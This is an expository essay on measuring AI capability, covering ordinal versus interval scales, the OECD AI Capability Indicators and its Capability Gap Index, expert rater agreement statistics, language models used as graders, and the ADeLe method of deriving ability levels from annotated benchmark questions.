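In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman devised a way to check whether a set of questions forms a ladder. On a perfect ladder, anyone who passes a higher step also passes all the lower ones, so you can tell which steps someone passed from the number they passed. Four steps allow 16 patterns of passes and failures, but only five of these fit a ladder: passing none, the lowest one, the lowest two, the lowest three, or all four.

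Real data rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman measured how close they came with a coefficient of reproducibility:

coefficient = 1 − (number of errors ÷ number of results)

An error is a result that would have to change for a system's results to fit the ladder. Suppose five systems attempt four steps, giving 20 results. Four systems fit, but the fifth passes steps 1 and 3 and fails steps 2 and 4. Changing one result would make it fit, so there is one error in 20 and the coefficient is 0.95. The usual standard is at least 0.90. A high coefficient can mislead if almost every system passes the easy steps and fails the hard ones, because errors are then rare whether or not the steps form a ladder.

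The OECD's problem-solving ratings may show a violation. Language models met some level 3 requirements, but the OECD rated them below level 3 because they were too brittle. Symbolic systems reached only level 2.

One level 2 requirement is combining qualitative reasoning with calculation, and one level 3 requirement is handling problems stated in ordinary language. Symbolic systems meet the first but not the second. Language models meet the second, as the OECD acknowledges, and if they fail the first, they show the opposite pattern. In that case, adding a level 1 requirement that both kinds of system meet gives six results with one error, and a coefficient of 0.83.

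Two kinds of system are far too few for that figure to mean much, but the pattern would matter because no order of the two requirements would fit both kinds. Swapping the requirements would make the language models fit the ladder, but the symbolic systems would then be the exception.

The OECD's ratings require consistent and reliable performance, so it could count the language models' brittle success as a failure. That would restore the order of the levels, but it would also hide that the models could do something symbolic systems couldn't. Two scales might work better, one for how a problem is stated and another for the reasoning it requires. To find out whether they would, the OECD would have to test many systems on the requirements of every level, including levels well above their ratings.

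Even a perfect ladder would not justify averaging ratings. Lewis, citing Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, notes that when every step is a strict pass or fail, a system that passes the ten easiest steps ranks above one that passes nine, but the results don't show how far apart the steps are.

### Lewis's argument that AI capability has no good interval scale

Some other measures of AI progress have units, but they may not reveal the distances between levels. Gregory Lewis, whose work the research organisation Forethought supported, argued in August 2026 that none of these measures can show how much more capable one system is than another. If he is right, claims that AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or making a big leap lack a sound basis.

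Lewis's argument depends on two links, one from a score to what the test measures, and one from that to the ability people care about. Even if both links are loose, the order of the scores still reflects the order of ability. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better. The size of a gap in scores reflects the size of the gap in ability only if both links are almost exact, which is rare. A 100-metre time comes close to this for running speed but not for football ability, because speed helps a footballer but a player who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good.

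This problem is easy to see in benchmark scores, where equal gains can differ in importance. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may matter more than all the earlier gains. A system that attempts scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even with a very low success rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a more sophisticated attempt. It combines results from about 50 benchmarks by assuming that

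score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, the logistic, that converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% put a model 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, level with it and 2 units above it. Going from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice as much progress as going from 27% to 50%.

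These distances depend on the choice of curve. Lewis points to a comparison in which a mostly straight line fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve, with scores of 0.8641 and 0.8683 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit. Lewis concedes that the choice hardly affects the overall trend. Simply ranking the models gives a very similar picture, with a correlation of about 0.97 between rank and index.

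More seriously, people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change along with the models. The index rose faster from 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared around then. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration. The evidence is far from conclusive, as Lewis says, because a real acceleration would look much the same.

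The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half of its attempts. Time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute increase from one model to the next would represent more progress than the entire earlier history of AI.

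Lewis rejects that conclusion and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Exponentially growing time horizons could then reflect steady growth in ability. On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is only about 1.3 doublings. The same data can be plotted on a linear or a logarithmic scale, and they do not show on which scale equal steps mean equal gains in capability.

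The Rasch model, a statistical method, can build an interval scale from test results, but only if every question separates strong AI systems from weak ones equally sharply. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Even then, the scale measures success at answering questions, which need not be proportional to ability at mathematics or programming. Mokken scaling assumes no particular shape for the curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer, so it can handle a wider range of data, but it produces only an order.

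Lewis makes a strong case against precise claims about rates of progress, but a weaker one against rough comparisons. People can rank some gaps without any scale. Lewis grants, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is much larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. Experts might similarly agree that the step from level 4 to level 5 in problem solving is bigger than the step from level 1 to level 2. Such agreement would provide more information than the order of the levels, but it still wouldn't tell anyone which numbers to average. Lewis also allows that AI research may eventually find a real scale, as physicists did for temperature after working for a long time with thermometers that disagreed.

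### Whether a legal threshold needs only an order

A supporter of level-based rules could argue that a law needs only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. A duty that applies from level 3 upwards divides systems into two groups, and relabelling the levels doesn't change which systems are in each. Schools use marks similarly, to set pass marks and rank students. Order is also enough for graduated duties, such as reporting from level 3 and an outside audit from level 4, and for a rule that covers systems at level 3 or above for language and level 4 or above for problem solving.

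The reply is correct for rules like these. It is wrong for rules that average levels across abilities, a method researchers have tried out for EU law, because relabeling the levels could move a system across the threshold. It is also wrong for fines proportional to the level, or an exemption for systems half a level below the threshold.

An ordinal scale also does not show where the threshold should be. A legislator choosing between level 3 and level 4 needs to know how much harm systems at each level could cause and how much the duty would cost their developers. Researchers could study both questions without knowing the distance between the levels, but they would need evidence from outside the scale. Lewis makes a similar point about forecasters who pick a time horizon at which AI will transform the economy and then calculate when the trend will reach it. Even if the calculation is sound,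 the forecast depends on whether AI with that time horizon would in fact transform the economy.

A legal threshold does not require equal steps between levels, but higher levels do have to carry more risk, and the "most aspects" rule makes that uncertain. Suppose only one of a level's five aspects is dangerous, say an ability to manipulate people. A system with three harmless aspects would fall under a duty attached to that level, while a system with the dangerous aspect and one other would not. A law that named the dangerous ability directly would avoid both mistakes. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes the indicators as too broad for evaluating specific AI applications, and a regulator deciding whether a duty applies to one model would need a similarly specific judgement.

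### The AI Capability Gap Index

The OECD's AI Exposure Measure, published in May 2026, uses the ratings in a way that does seem to depend on the distances between them. It compares AI's abilities with those that occupations require and expresses the difference as an AI Capability Gap Index. A low value means AI is close to having the abilities an occupation needs.

In *Policy use cases*, the OECD had already outlined how such a measure could work. Job experts would be surveyed to judge the levels that a sample of occupations and tasks require. AI-based techniques and statistical inference would then extend these judgements to the roughly 900 occupations in O\*NET, an American database of jobs. Finally, the OECD would calculate the gap between each required level and AI's current level.

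One of the OECD's examples is a teacher who adapts lessons to the needs of different students. The OECD tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 for both language and social interaction, and level 4 for problem solving. The published AI ratings for these abilities are 3, 2 and 2, so subtraction gives gaps of 2, 3 and 2.

The OECD appears to calculate its index by adding such gaps together. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports values of 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for education and 6.4 for community and social services. On a five-level scale, neither a single gap nor an average of gaps can exceed 4, so values of 5.8 and 6.4 point to a sum, unless the OECD weights or rescales the gaps in some other way. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* also refers to a "total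 gap index". The gaps in the teaching example add up to 7, which is much closer to the published 5.8 for education than their average of about 2.3.

Ranking occupations by the sum of their nine gaps gives the same order as ranking them by the mean, because the sum is nine times the mean. Both rankings depend on the numbers used to label the levels. Suppose that AI is at level 2 for every ability. Job X requires level 4 for one ability, a total gap of 2, and job Y requires level 3 for three abilities, a total gap of 3, so AI appears closer to job X. If the levels were instead labelled 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, job X would have a gap of 4 and job Y would still have a gap of 3, so AI would appear closer to job Y.

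The OECD's summary defends the measure as transparent, forward-looking and easy to update, and adds that the actual effects on jobs will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. These are reasonable points about how to use the index, but they don't address whether its levels can be added and subtracted. Il Foglio's *In Italia c'è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell'AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026) reports values of 5.5 for management and 5.7 for health professionals. A difference that small could easily disappear or reverse if the levels were numbered differently. The difference between 0.8 for office work and 6.4 for social services is much more likely to remain. The OECD could check by recalculating the index with several spacings between levels and reporting which rankings stay the same.

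A gap of exactly zero is the most secure result if the index counts only the abilities in which AI falls short, because it means that AI meets every required level, and relabelling the levels can't change that. According to Wealth Professional, billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero.

But a zero gap doesn't mean that a single system could do the job. If the index uses the published ratings, it combines the best levels of different kinds of AI. Language models set the rating for language, and the board-game program AlphaZero set the rating for creativity. A job that required level 3 for both would have no gap in either ability, although language models fell short of level 3 for creativity and AlphaZero cannot hold a conversation. The OECD wrote in *Policy use cases* that full automation is possible where AI has all the required capabilities. That follows only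 if one system has them all, or if several systems can do the job together.

The OECD also considered what would happen if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level. Wealth Professional reports that exposure would then spread to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management. Listing the jobs whose requirements AI would newly meet only requires the levels to be in order, so the list is sound if the ability ratings and job requirements are sound. The list can't show how soon AI might rise a level, because one level could take a year for language and ten years for metacognition.

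## Whether expert raters agree and whether their ratings last

Counting and comparing levels is useful only if the levels are right. For the OECD's indicators, that depends on whether another panel of experts would have chosen the same levels and whether those levels still describe current AI. The OECD had evidence on both points before it published the indicators, because it had twice asked computer scientists whether AI could pass a test designed for adults.

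### The adult skills studies

The test was the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which measures how well people aged 16 to 65 handle texts and numbers in everyday life. Its questions have difficulty levels from below 1 to 5, which are separate from the AI indicators' levels. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and judged whether computers could answer each question, choosing yes, no or maybe. According to the OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, computers were already close to matching the skills of most working adults.

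The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with 11 experts, six of whom had taken part in 2016. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the experts rated each of 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions from 0% (confident that AI could not solve it) to 100% (confident that it could). They had to imagine a team with a year and one million dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test.

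Each expert then received their own ratings and the group average, and the group discussed the results online for four hours. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, see the group's ratings, and rate again until they converge. The experts could change their ratings after the discussion, but none did.

The OECD counted a question as solvable by AI if most of the experts with a definite opinion thought it was. By this measure, AI's expected score in literacy rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021, while an average adult would score 50%. In numeracy, AI's expected score fell by 14 percentage points, to 66%. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* calls this decline implausible.

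The make-up of the panel partly explains why AI seemed to have declined in numeracy. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* also reports separate results for the six experts who took part both times. Their majority ratings in numeracy rose from 54% to 93% for level 3 questions and from 20% to 60% for the hardest ones.

Even these six did not all change their ratings in the same direction. Ken Forbus, who later co-wrote the OECD's problem-solving scale, raised his average numeracy rating from 51% to 98%. Vasile Rus lowered his from 70% to 2%. Rus explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system that could handle such tasks as flexibly as a person.

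### Why the experts disagreed

The experts on the 2021 panel disagreed sharply about AI's numeracy. Five gave AI an average rating of 20% or less, and four gave it 80% or more. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that at least two-thirds of the experts with a definite opinion agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions, but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. When the OECD gave less weight to less confident answers, the number of numeracy questions with that much agreement fell to three.

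One disputed question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks for the travel expenses of the last trip, which take one multiplication and one addition to calculate. Some experts rated AI high on this question because developers could train a system on many similar tables. Others rated it low because they doubted that a single system could solve this question and all the others in the test, which include maps, graphs and photographs. The OECD had told the experts to imagine one system for the whole test, but some still judged each question separately.

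Another question asks how many bottles are in a picture. Counting is easy for a computer, but the packaging hides many of the bottles. The experts rated AI lower on this question than on any other because they were judging its vision rather than its numeracy.

The OECD then recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning, gave them more information about the test, and asked them to describe the system they had in mind. Their ratings in September 2022 still ranged from very low to very high. This time they understood the task in the same way and agreed that AI would soon be able to pass the test. But three thought a year of development would be enough, so they gave middling or high ratings, while the fourth rated what existing techniques could do.

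In both rounds, much of the disagreement was over what the question meant rather than over AI itself. Better instructions can reduce this, but the OECD's rule for its indicators leaves similar room for interpretation. To judge whether AI "consistently and reliably" has "most aspects" of an ability, an expert must also decide how general the system should be and how much preparation to allow it.

### Forecasts and real test results

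The experts also predicted how AI would do in 2026. Three members of the 2016 panel expected it to solve 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by then, less than the full panel believed AI could already solve in 2016. The 2021 panel and the four specialists both predicted 100% for numeracy, and the panel also predicted 100% for literacy.

The OECD does not appear to have tested real language models on the adult survey, so nobody can check these judgements directly. The nearest comparison is a study, described in the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, that gave two versions of GPT questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, solved 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. GPT-4 solved 85% and 84%.

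In a separate OECD study in 2022, experts were on average 61% confident that AI could solve a set of PISA science questions. GPT-3.5 solved 66% of them, which is close, though average confidence and the share of questions solved are different quantities. The experts' estimate was about right in 2022 but far too low once GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

### How to measure agreement

The OECD measured agreement by the average size of the majority, which was 78% for literacy and 62% for numeracy. These figures overstate agreement, because a majority can never be smaller than half. Leaving out uncertain answers, about 13 of the 15 experts answered a typical numeracy question. If 13 people answered by tossing a coin, the average majority would be about 61%. The experts therefore agreed on numeracy hardly more than they would have by chance, although they were not guessing, since most of them leaned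 consistently one way. For literacy, coin tosses would give about 64%, so the experts agreed more than chance would explain.

Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighted version suits ordinal scales because it treats a disagreement of two levels as worse than a disagreement of one:

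weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose one rater places four systems at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another places them at 1, 3, 3 and 4. They differ by one level on the second system. A common choice is to square each difference, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.25. To find the disagreement expected by chance, we pair each of the first rater's four ratings with each of the second rater's and average the 16 squared differences, which gives 2.5. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.90.

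If the second rater had placed the second system at level 4, the raters would still agree on three of the four systems, but their one disagreement would be larger.

| First rater | Second rater | Ordinary kappa | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Ordinary kappa counts only exact matches, so it is the same in both cases. Weighted kappa falls, but it treats the steps between levels as equal because it subtracts one level from another.

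Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordinal data that avoids this assumption. It measures the distance between two levels as the number of ratings between them, plus half the ratings at each of the two levels. In the first row of the table, level 2 received one rating and level 3 received three, so the distance between them is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Relabelling the levels would not change this distance. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, which would suit a panel whose members each know only some of the abilities.

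All of these statistics can be low when raters use only a small part of the scale. Suppose two raters each place nine of ten systems at level 3 and one at level 2, but choose different systems for level 2. They agree on eight of the ten, yet ordinary kappa is −0.11, because raters assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. The OECD's nine published ratings all fall at levels 2 and 3, so a useful study of agreement would have to include older and weaker systems as well as the best ones.

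The OECD does not appear to have published a kappa, an alpha or even an average majority for its indicators. It describes the experts' reasons and names a borderline case, but readers can't tell whether the panel was nearly unanimous about level 2 for problem solving or almost evenly split. To calculate agreement, the OECD would need each expert's rating from before any discussion.

### Language models as raters

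Panels of experts are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other AI systems. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested how well this works using 45,796 existing ratings by American workers, who had judged AI responses to tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. On the nine-point scale, 1 meant the response needed a complete rework, and 7 or higher meant it was usable without edits.

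Lyu and Thompson illustrate the problem with a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A model rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model ranks them in the same order as the worker, but the worker would accept three of them and the model would accept none.

They compared 33 set-ups, built from models of six families with different prompts, examples and training, against 4,501 of the ratings. To test ordering, they took pairs of responses to the same task to which workers had given different scores, and checked whether the model preferred the same one as the workers. Guessing would score 0.5. All 33 set-ups scored higher, and 25 reached at least 0.60. The best reached 0.658, but a simple statistical method that used only the words in each response, and was trained on other workers' ratings, reached 0.643.

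The models' rating levels were much further off than their ordering. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% and Llama-3.3-70B accepted 97.9%. Doing well at ordering did not help much, since Opus and a fine-tuned model had almost identical ordering scores but average ratings 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale.

A model could come close to the workers' average rating and still misjudge how many responses were acceptable. GPT-OSS-120B's average rating was only 0.12 points above the workers' average, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses because many of its scores fell close to the cut-off. Such errors also affect conclusions about whole occupations. Workers found most of the sampled responses acceptable in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough data, while Opus did so in 0.3%.

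Lyu and Thompson removed nearly all of the average error by adjusting the models' scores to match workers' ratings. But when they applied the cut-off of 7 to the adjusted scores, the acceptance rates were still typically wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Adjusting the acceptance rate directly brought it within 0.1 points overall, though using the workers' average rate without the models did too. The adjusted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings.

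Each response had only one worker's rating, so the study can't show whether the worker or the model was wrong in a given case. But the models can't all be right, because the same responses cannot be both 3% and 98% acceptable. Similarly, if a regulator used a language model to apply level descriptors, the model might rank ten systems correctly and still put all of them below a threshold that half of them should pass. The regulator would have to check the model's ratings against those of human experts, particularly near the threshold.

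### Conclusions drawn from old models

Even a rating that all experts accept describes AI only at a certain date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far research on language models trails the technology. They identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For those with enough data, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

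The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when most of the tests took place. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report their test dates may be more careful to use recent models, so the true gap could lie between the two figures. Lewis's doubts about whether the index has equal steps apply to both figures.

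In an estimated 52.5% of the papers' abstracts, the researchers drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models they tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers used a small, cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions are wrong.

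The OECD avoids part of this problem by dating its ratings and naming the systems they are based on. But people who repeat a statement such as "AI is at level 2 for problem solving" can easily leave out the date, and by December 2026 that statement was two years old.

### Applying the 2024 descriptors to the AI of late 2026

One way to see how much the ratings have aged is to apply the OECD's descriptors for language and problem solving to the leading systems of late 2026. This is not an official rating, and a proper one would need a panel and tests designed for each descriptor. Most of the results used here come from somewhat older systems, so they indicate the minimum that the leading systems can do.

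The International AI Safety Report records gold-medal performance by AI on mathematics olympiad questions for 2025. That performance clearly meets one requirement of level 3 for language, which is some problem solving and logic.

The Olympiad medals are limited evidence of AI's level on the OECD's problem-solving scale. The scale takes into account both the expert knowledge a problem requires and the work of turning a messy situation into a well-defined problem. Olympiad questions require exceptional skill, but the examiners have already stated them precisely, so in that respect they resemble the problems at level 1.

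They also do not show that language models are now robust enough for level 3. The OECD judged them too brittle for it in 2024. Better evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source software projects. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a result in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of them, averaged over 25 trials. The reports are in ordinary language, so the model has to work out what is wrong in the code. But the reports are public, so some may have appeared in its training data.

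| Scale and level | Requirement | Outcome of the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Language 3 | Some problem solving and logic | Plainly met |
| Language 4 | Web-scale knowledge; analysis of complex subjects | Plainly met |
| Language 4 | Appropriate interpretation of context | Probably met |
| Language 4 | All modalities; very diverse languages | Raters could differ |
| Language 4 | Continuous learning | Raters could differ |
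| Problem solving 2 | Qualitative reasoning combined with calculation | Plainly met |
| Problem solving 3 | Translating problems from everyday language into a structured model | Plainly met |
| Problem solving 3 | Social and ethical problems; other people's beliefs | Probably met |
| Problem solving 4 | Some professional problems | Plainly met |
| Problem solving 4 | Identifying what needs solving in a complex social environment | Raters could differ |
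| Problem solving 4 | Building rapport; learning from experience | Raters could differ |

Level 3 is no longer a borderline rating for language, because weak reasoning, one of the main reasons for doubt in 2024, has since improved. Whether language reaches level 4 depends on how a rater counts "most" aspects. If the rater treats the scale's six dimensions as the aspects and weights them equally, knowledge, reasoning and the interpretation of context make up only half. A fourth dimension, which could be modalities, languages or learning, would be enough for "most".

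Learning is the hardest of these to judge. A developer can let a system save notes and read them in later conversations. One rater might count this as continuous learning, while another might require the model itself to change with experience. Under the stricter rule in the OECD's methods chapter, the second rater would have to choose level 3 no matter how well the system did on the other five dimensions.

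AI's 2024 rating of level 2 for problem solving now looks out of date. The olympiad and software results weaken the objection that AI is brittle, at least for well-defined problems. A cautious rater might still want new tests of social and ethical problems before agreeing to level 3, but such problems are only part of the descriptor.

There is some evidence for level 4. In Lyu and Thompson's data, workers found most AI responses to tasks from their own occupations usable, even though the responses came from 47 versions of AI systems and not only the best ones. That is enough to meet the level's standard of "some" professional problems.

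But the systems received tasks that were already defined, so the ratings don't show whether they could identify what needs solving in a complex social environment. Their reliability is also open to dispute, since workers rejected almost four in ten of the responses, though the best systems may have done better. Careful raters could therefore disagree about whether to choose level 3 or level 4 for problem solving. To settle the matter, the OECD could give a system the emails and meeting notes of a troubled workplace, without mentioning any problem, and see how often it identifies what is wrong.

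## Test batteries that turn task results into ability levels

Experts would have less to argue about if a system's level came from its results on a set of tasks, but a test score depends on the questions as well as the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on questions from the mathematics exam AIME. No one can tell from that score whether the model would solve the easiest question or the hardest, and the score is a poor predictor of its results on other mathematics tests.

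The ADeLe method (short for annotated demand levels) first rates the questions, then uses a system's successes and failures to estimate its level on each of 18 scales. The 2025 preprint covers 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, up to OpenAI's o1. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

### From questions to ability levels

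Each scale has a rubric that describes demand levels from 0 (none) to 5+, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover mental abilities, including logical reasoning and three parts of metacognition. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability.

The same question can have very different levels on different scales. In one false-belief test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

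Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions from 20 public benchmarks and removed those that GPT-4o considered badly flawed, for instance because the official answer seemed wrong. GPT-4o then applied every rubric to the remaining 16,108 questions, producing 289,944 labels. A person who checked 50 of the questions flagged for wrong official answers agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not tell for the rest, so the filtering may have removed some sound but difficult questions.

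When ADeLe measures an ability, it excludes questions that demand a higher level of anything else. At level 2, for example, it keeps only questions that demand exactly level 2 of that ability and no more than level 2 of anything else. It excludes a question that also requires level 5 knowledge of medicine, because a system might fail it for lack of medical knowledge. For knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 questions remain.

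The next step is to calculate the system's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The system's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of questions at level 3 and 40% at level 4. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at

3 + (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) ≈ 3.67

An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points gives almost the same answer, 3.68. An ability of 3.67 means the system would fail about half the questions at that level, which is a weaker claim than the OECD's "consistently and reliably".

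Meta's Llama-3.1-405B shows how an ability differs from a score. It answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of the 699 level 5 questions to the test would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

The numbers are less dependable at both ends of the scale. Zhou and colleagues report the area under the curve, which nearly equals the 50% point if the system succeeds on almost all the easiest questions. The two can differ widely for a weak system. If its success rate is 50% at level 1 and the odds of success fall by only 39% per level, the area is 1.95, nearly twice the 50% point.

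The battery has few questions at level 5, its highest level, and the best models still answered many of them correctly. Any estimate of ability above 5 therefore depends on extending the curve beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20. They propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which would need much harder questions.

### Whether each curve measures a separate ability

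Leaving out questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured doesn't fully isolate that ability, because the other demands can still rise along with it. A question at level 2 of metacognition can require at most level 2 logic and knowledge, but one at level 4 can require up to level 4 of each. A system with excellent metacognition but weak logic might therefore fail the level 4 questions because of the logic, and its metacognition curve would fall as a result.

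In principle, even a demand that had no effect on success could produce a falling curve in this way. The size of the problem depends on how often high demands occur together. In the ADeLe questions, the demand for learning and abstraction is strongly correlated with the demands for metacognition and logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that the abilities are still distinct because a question can be high in one and low in another, but measuring them separately requires enough questions of that kind.

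A better test would use pairs of questions that differ in only one demand. For example, both questions could require the same logic and knowledge, but one would also require the system to notice that a necessary fact was missing. If the system succeeded less often on the questions with a missing fact, the extra metacognitive demand would be the likely reason.

### How well people and GPT-4o agree on the labels

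Five of the researchers checked the labels on 50 questions for each of the 18 rubrics. Three people rated each question separately, and the group then discussed the larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers measured agreement with r_WG, an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. GPT-4o's lowest score was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences such as medicine and law.

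These figures are less impressive than they look. The index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that would result from choosing levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

Random ratings on a six-level scale have a variance of about 2.92. Two ratings that differ by one level have a variance of 0.5, so r_WG is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.92 = 0.83. Two raters could therefore differ by one level on every question and still score 0.83. An average of 0.86 shows that GPT-4o was usually close to the consensus, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o usually chose the same level.

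Small errors in both directions would partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but if GPT-4o rated every question half a level too high, every system's ability would also come out about half a level too high. Replacing GPT-4o as the annotator with a newer model that applied the rubrics more strictly would have the same effect to some degree, so ratings from different years are comparable only if the annotator stays the same or someone checks the new one against the old.

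### Predicting success on new tasks

Labels that reflect what makes questions difficult should help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a simple statistical model on the demand levels and a measure of how hard each question is to guess. They compared it with a predictor that used the words in the question and with a version of Llama trained to predict success from the full text.

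The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Words in the question | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
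| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predicted success no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they predicted it better on new ones. Their probabilities were also more realistic on new benchmarks, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

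This predictive accuracy is the strongest evidence for ADeLe, and the OECD's ratings lack evidence of this kind. But the predictions were weakest where a regulator would most need them. For o1, the most capable model in the study, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to gaps in the training questions, including a shortage of very hard ones.

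*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, proposes using ADeLe to classify models under the AI Act. The study overstates these results when it says that ADeLe "routinely achieved" 0.85 or higher. Only five of the 15 models reached that figure on familiar tasks, only GPT-4o did on new tasks, and none did on new benchmarks.

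The predictions also support the labels on the questions more directly than they support the ability levels. The statistical model learned from each system's successes and failures which combinations of demands that system could handle, and it did not use the 18 ability levels. Zhou and colleagues add that six of the demands were enough to predict almost as well. Good predictions are therefore not evidence for 18 separate abilities.

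### What the labels showed about existing benchmarks

The same labels can show whether a benchmark tests what it is meant to test. One set of questions from a Chinese civil service exam is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but according to the labels, it also requires considerable ability in nearly every other area, apart from spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model could therefore do badly because it lacked knowledge or misread the text. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in the reasoning part of LiveBench, a widely used collection of tests.

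Other benchmarks, such as TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason, which test reasoning about time, have questions that vary too little in difficulty. Two models with quite different abilities could both pass or both fail nearly all of them. Only about 300 questions in the whole battery were usable for measuring the understanding of other minds, so the results for that ability are uncertain.

The labels are GPT-4o's judgements about the questions, so they are content evidence, much like an expert review of an exam. They can show that a logic test contains a lot of chemistry. To find out whether the chemistry lowers a model's score, someone would have to rewrite the questions without it and test the model again.

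### Whether the levels form a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues say they designed the levels as a ratio scale. Zero means a question makes no demand on an ability, and they want a level 6 question to demand twice as much as a level 3 question. They explain "twice as much" using the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 70% chance gives odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. Their preprint states that when the demand doubles, the logarithm of these odds halves. Burden and colleagues repeat this as ADeLe's convention.

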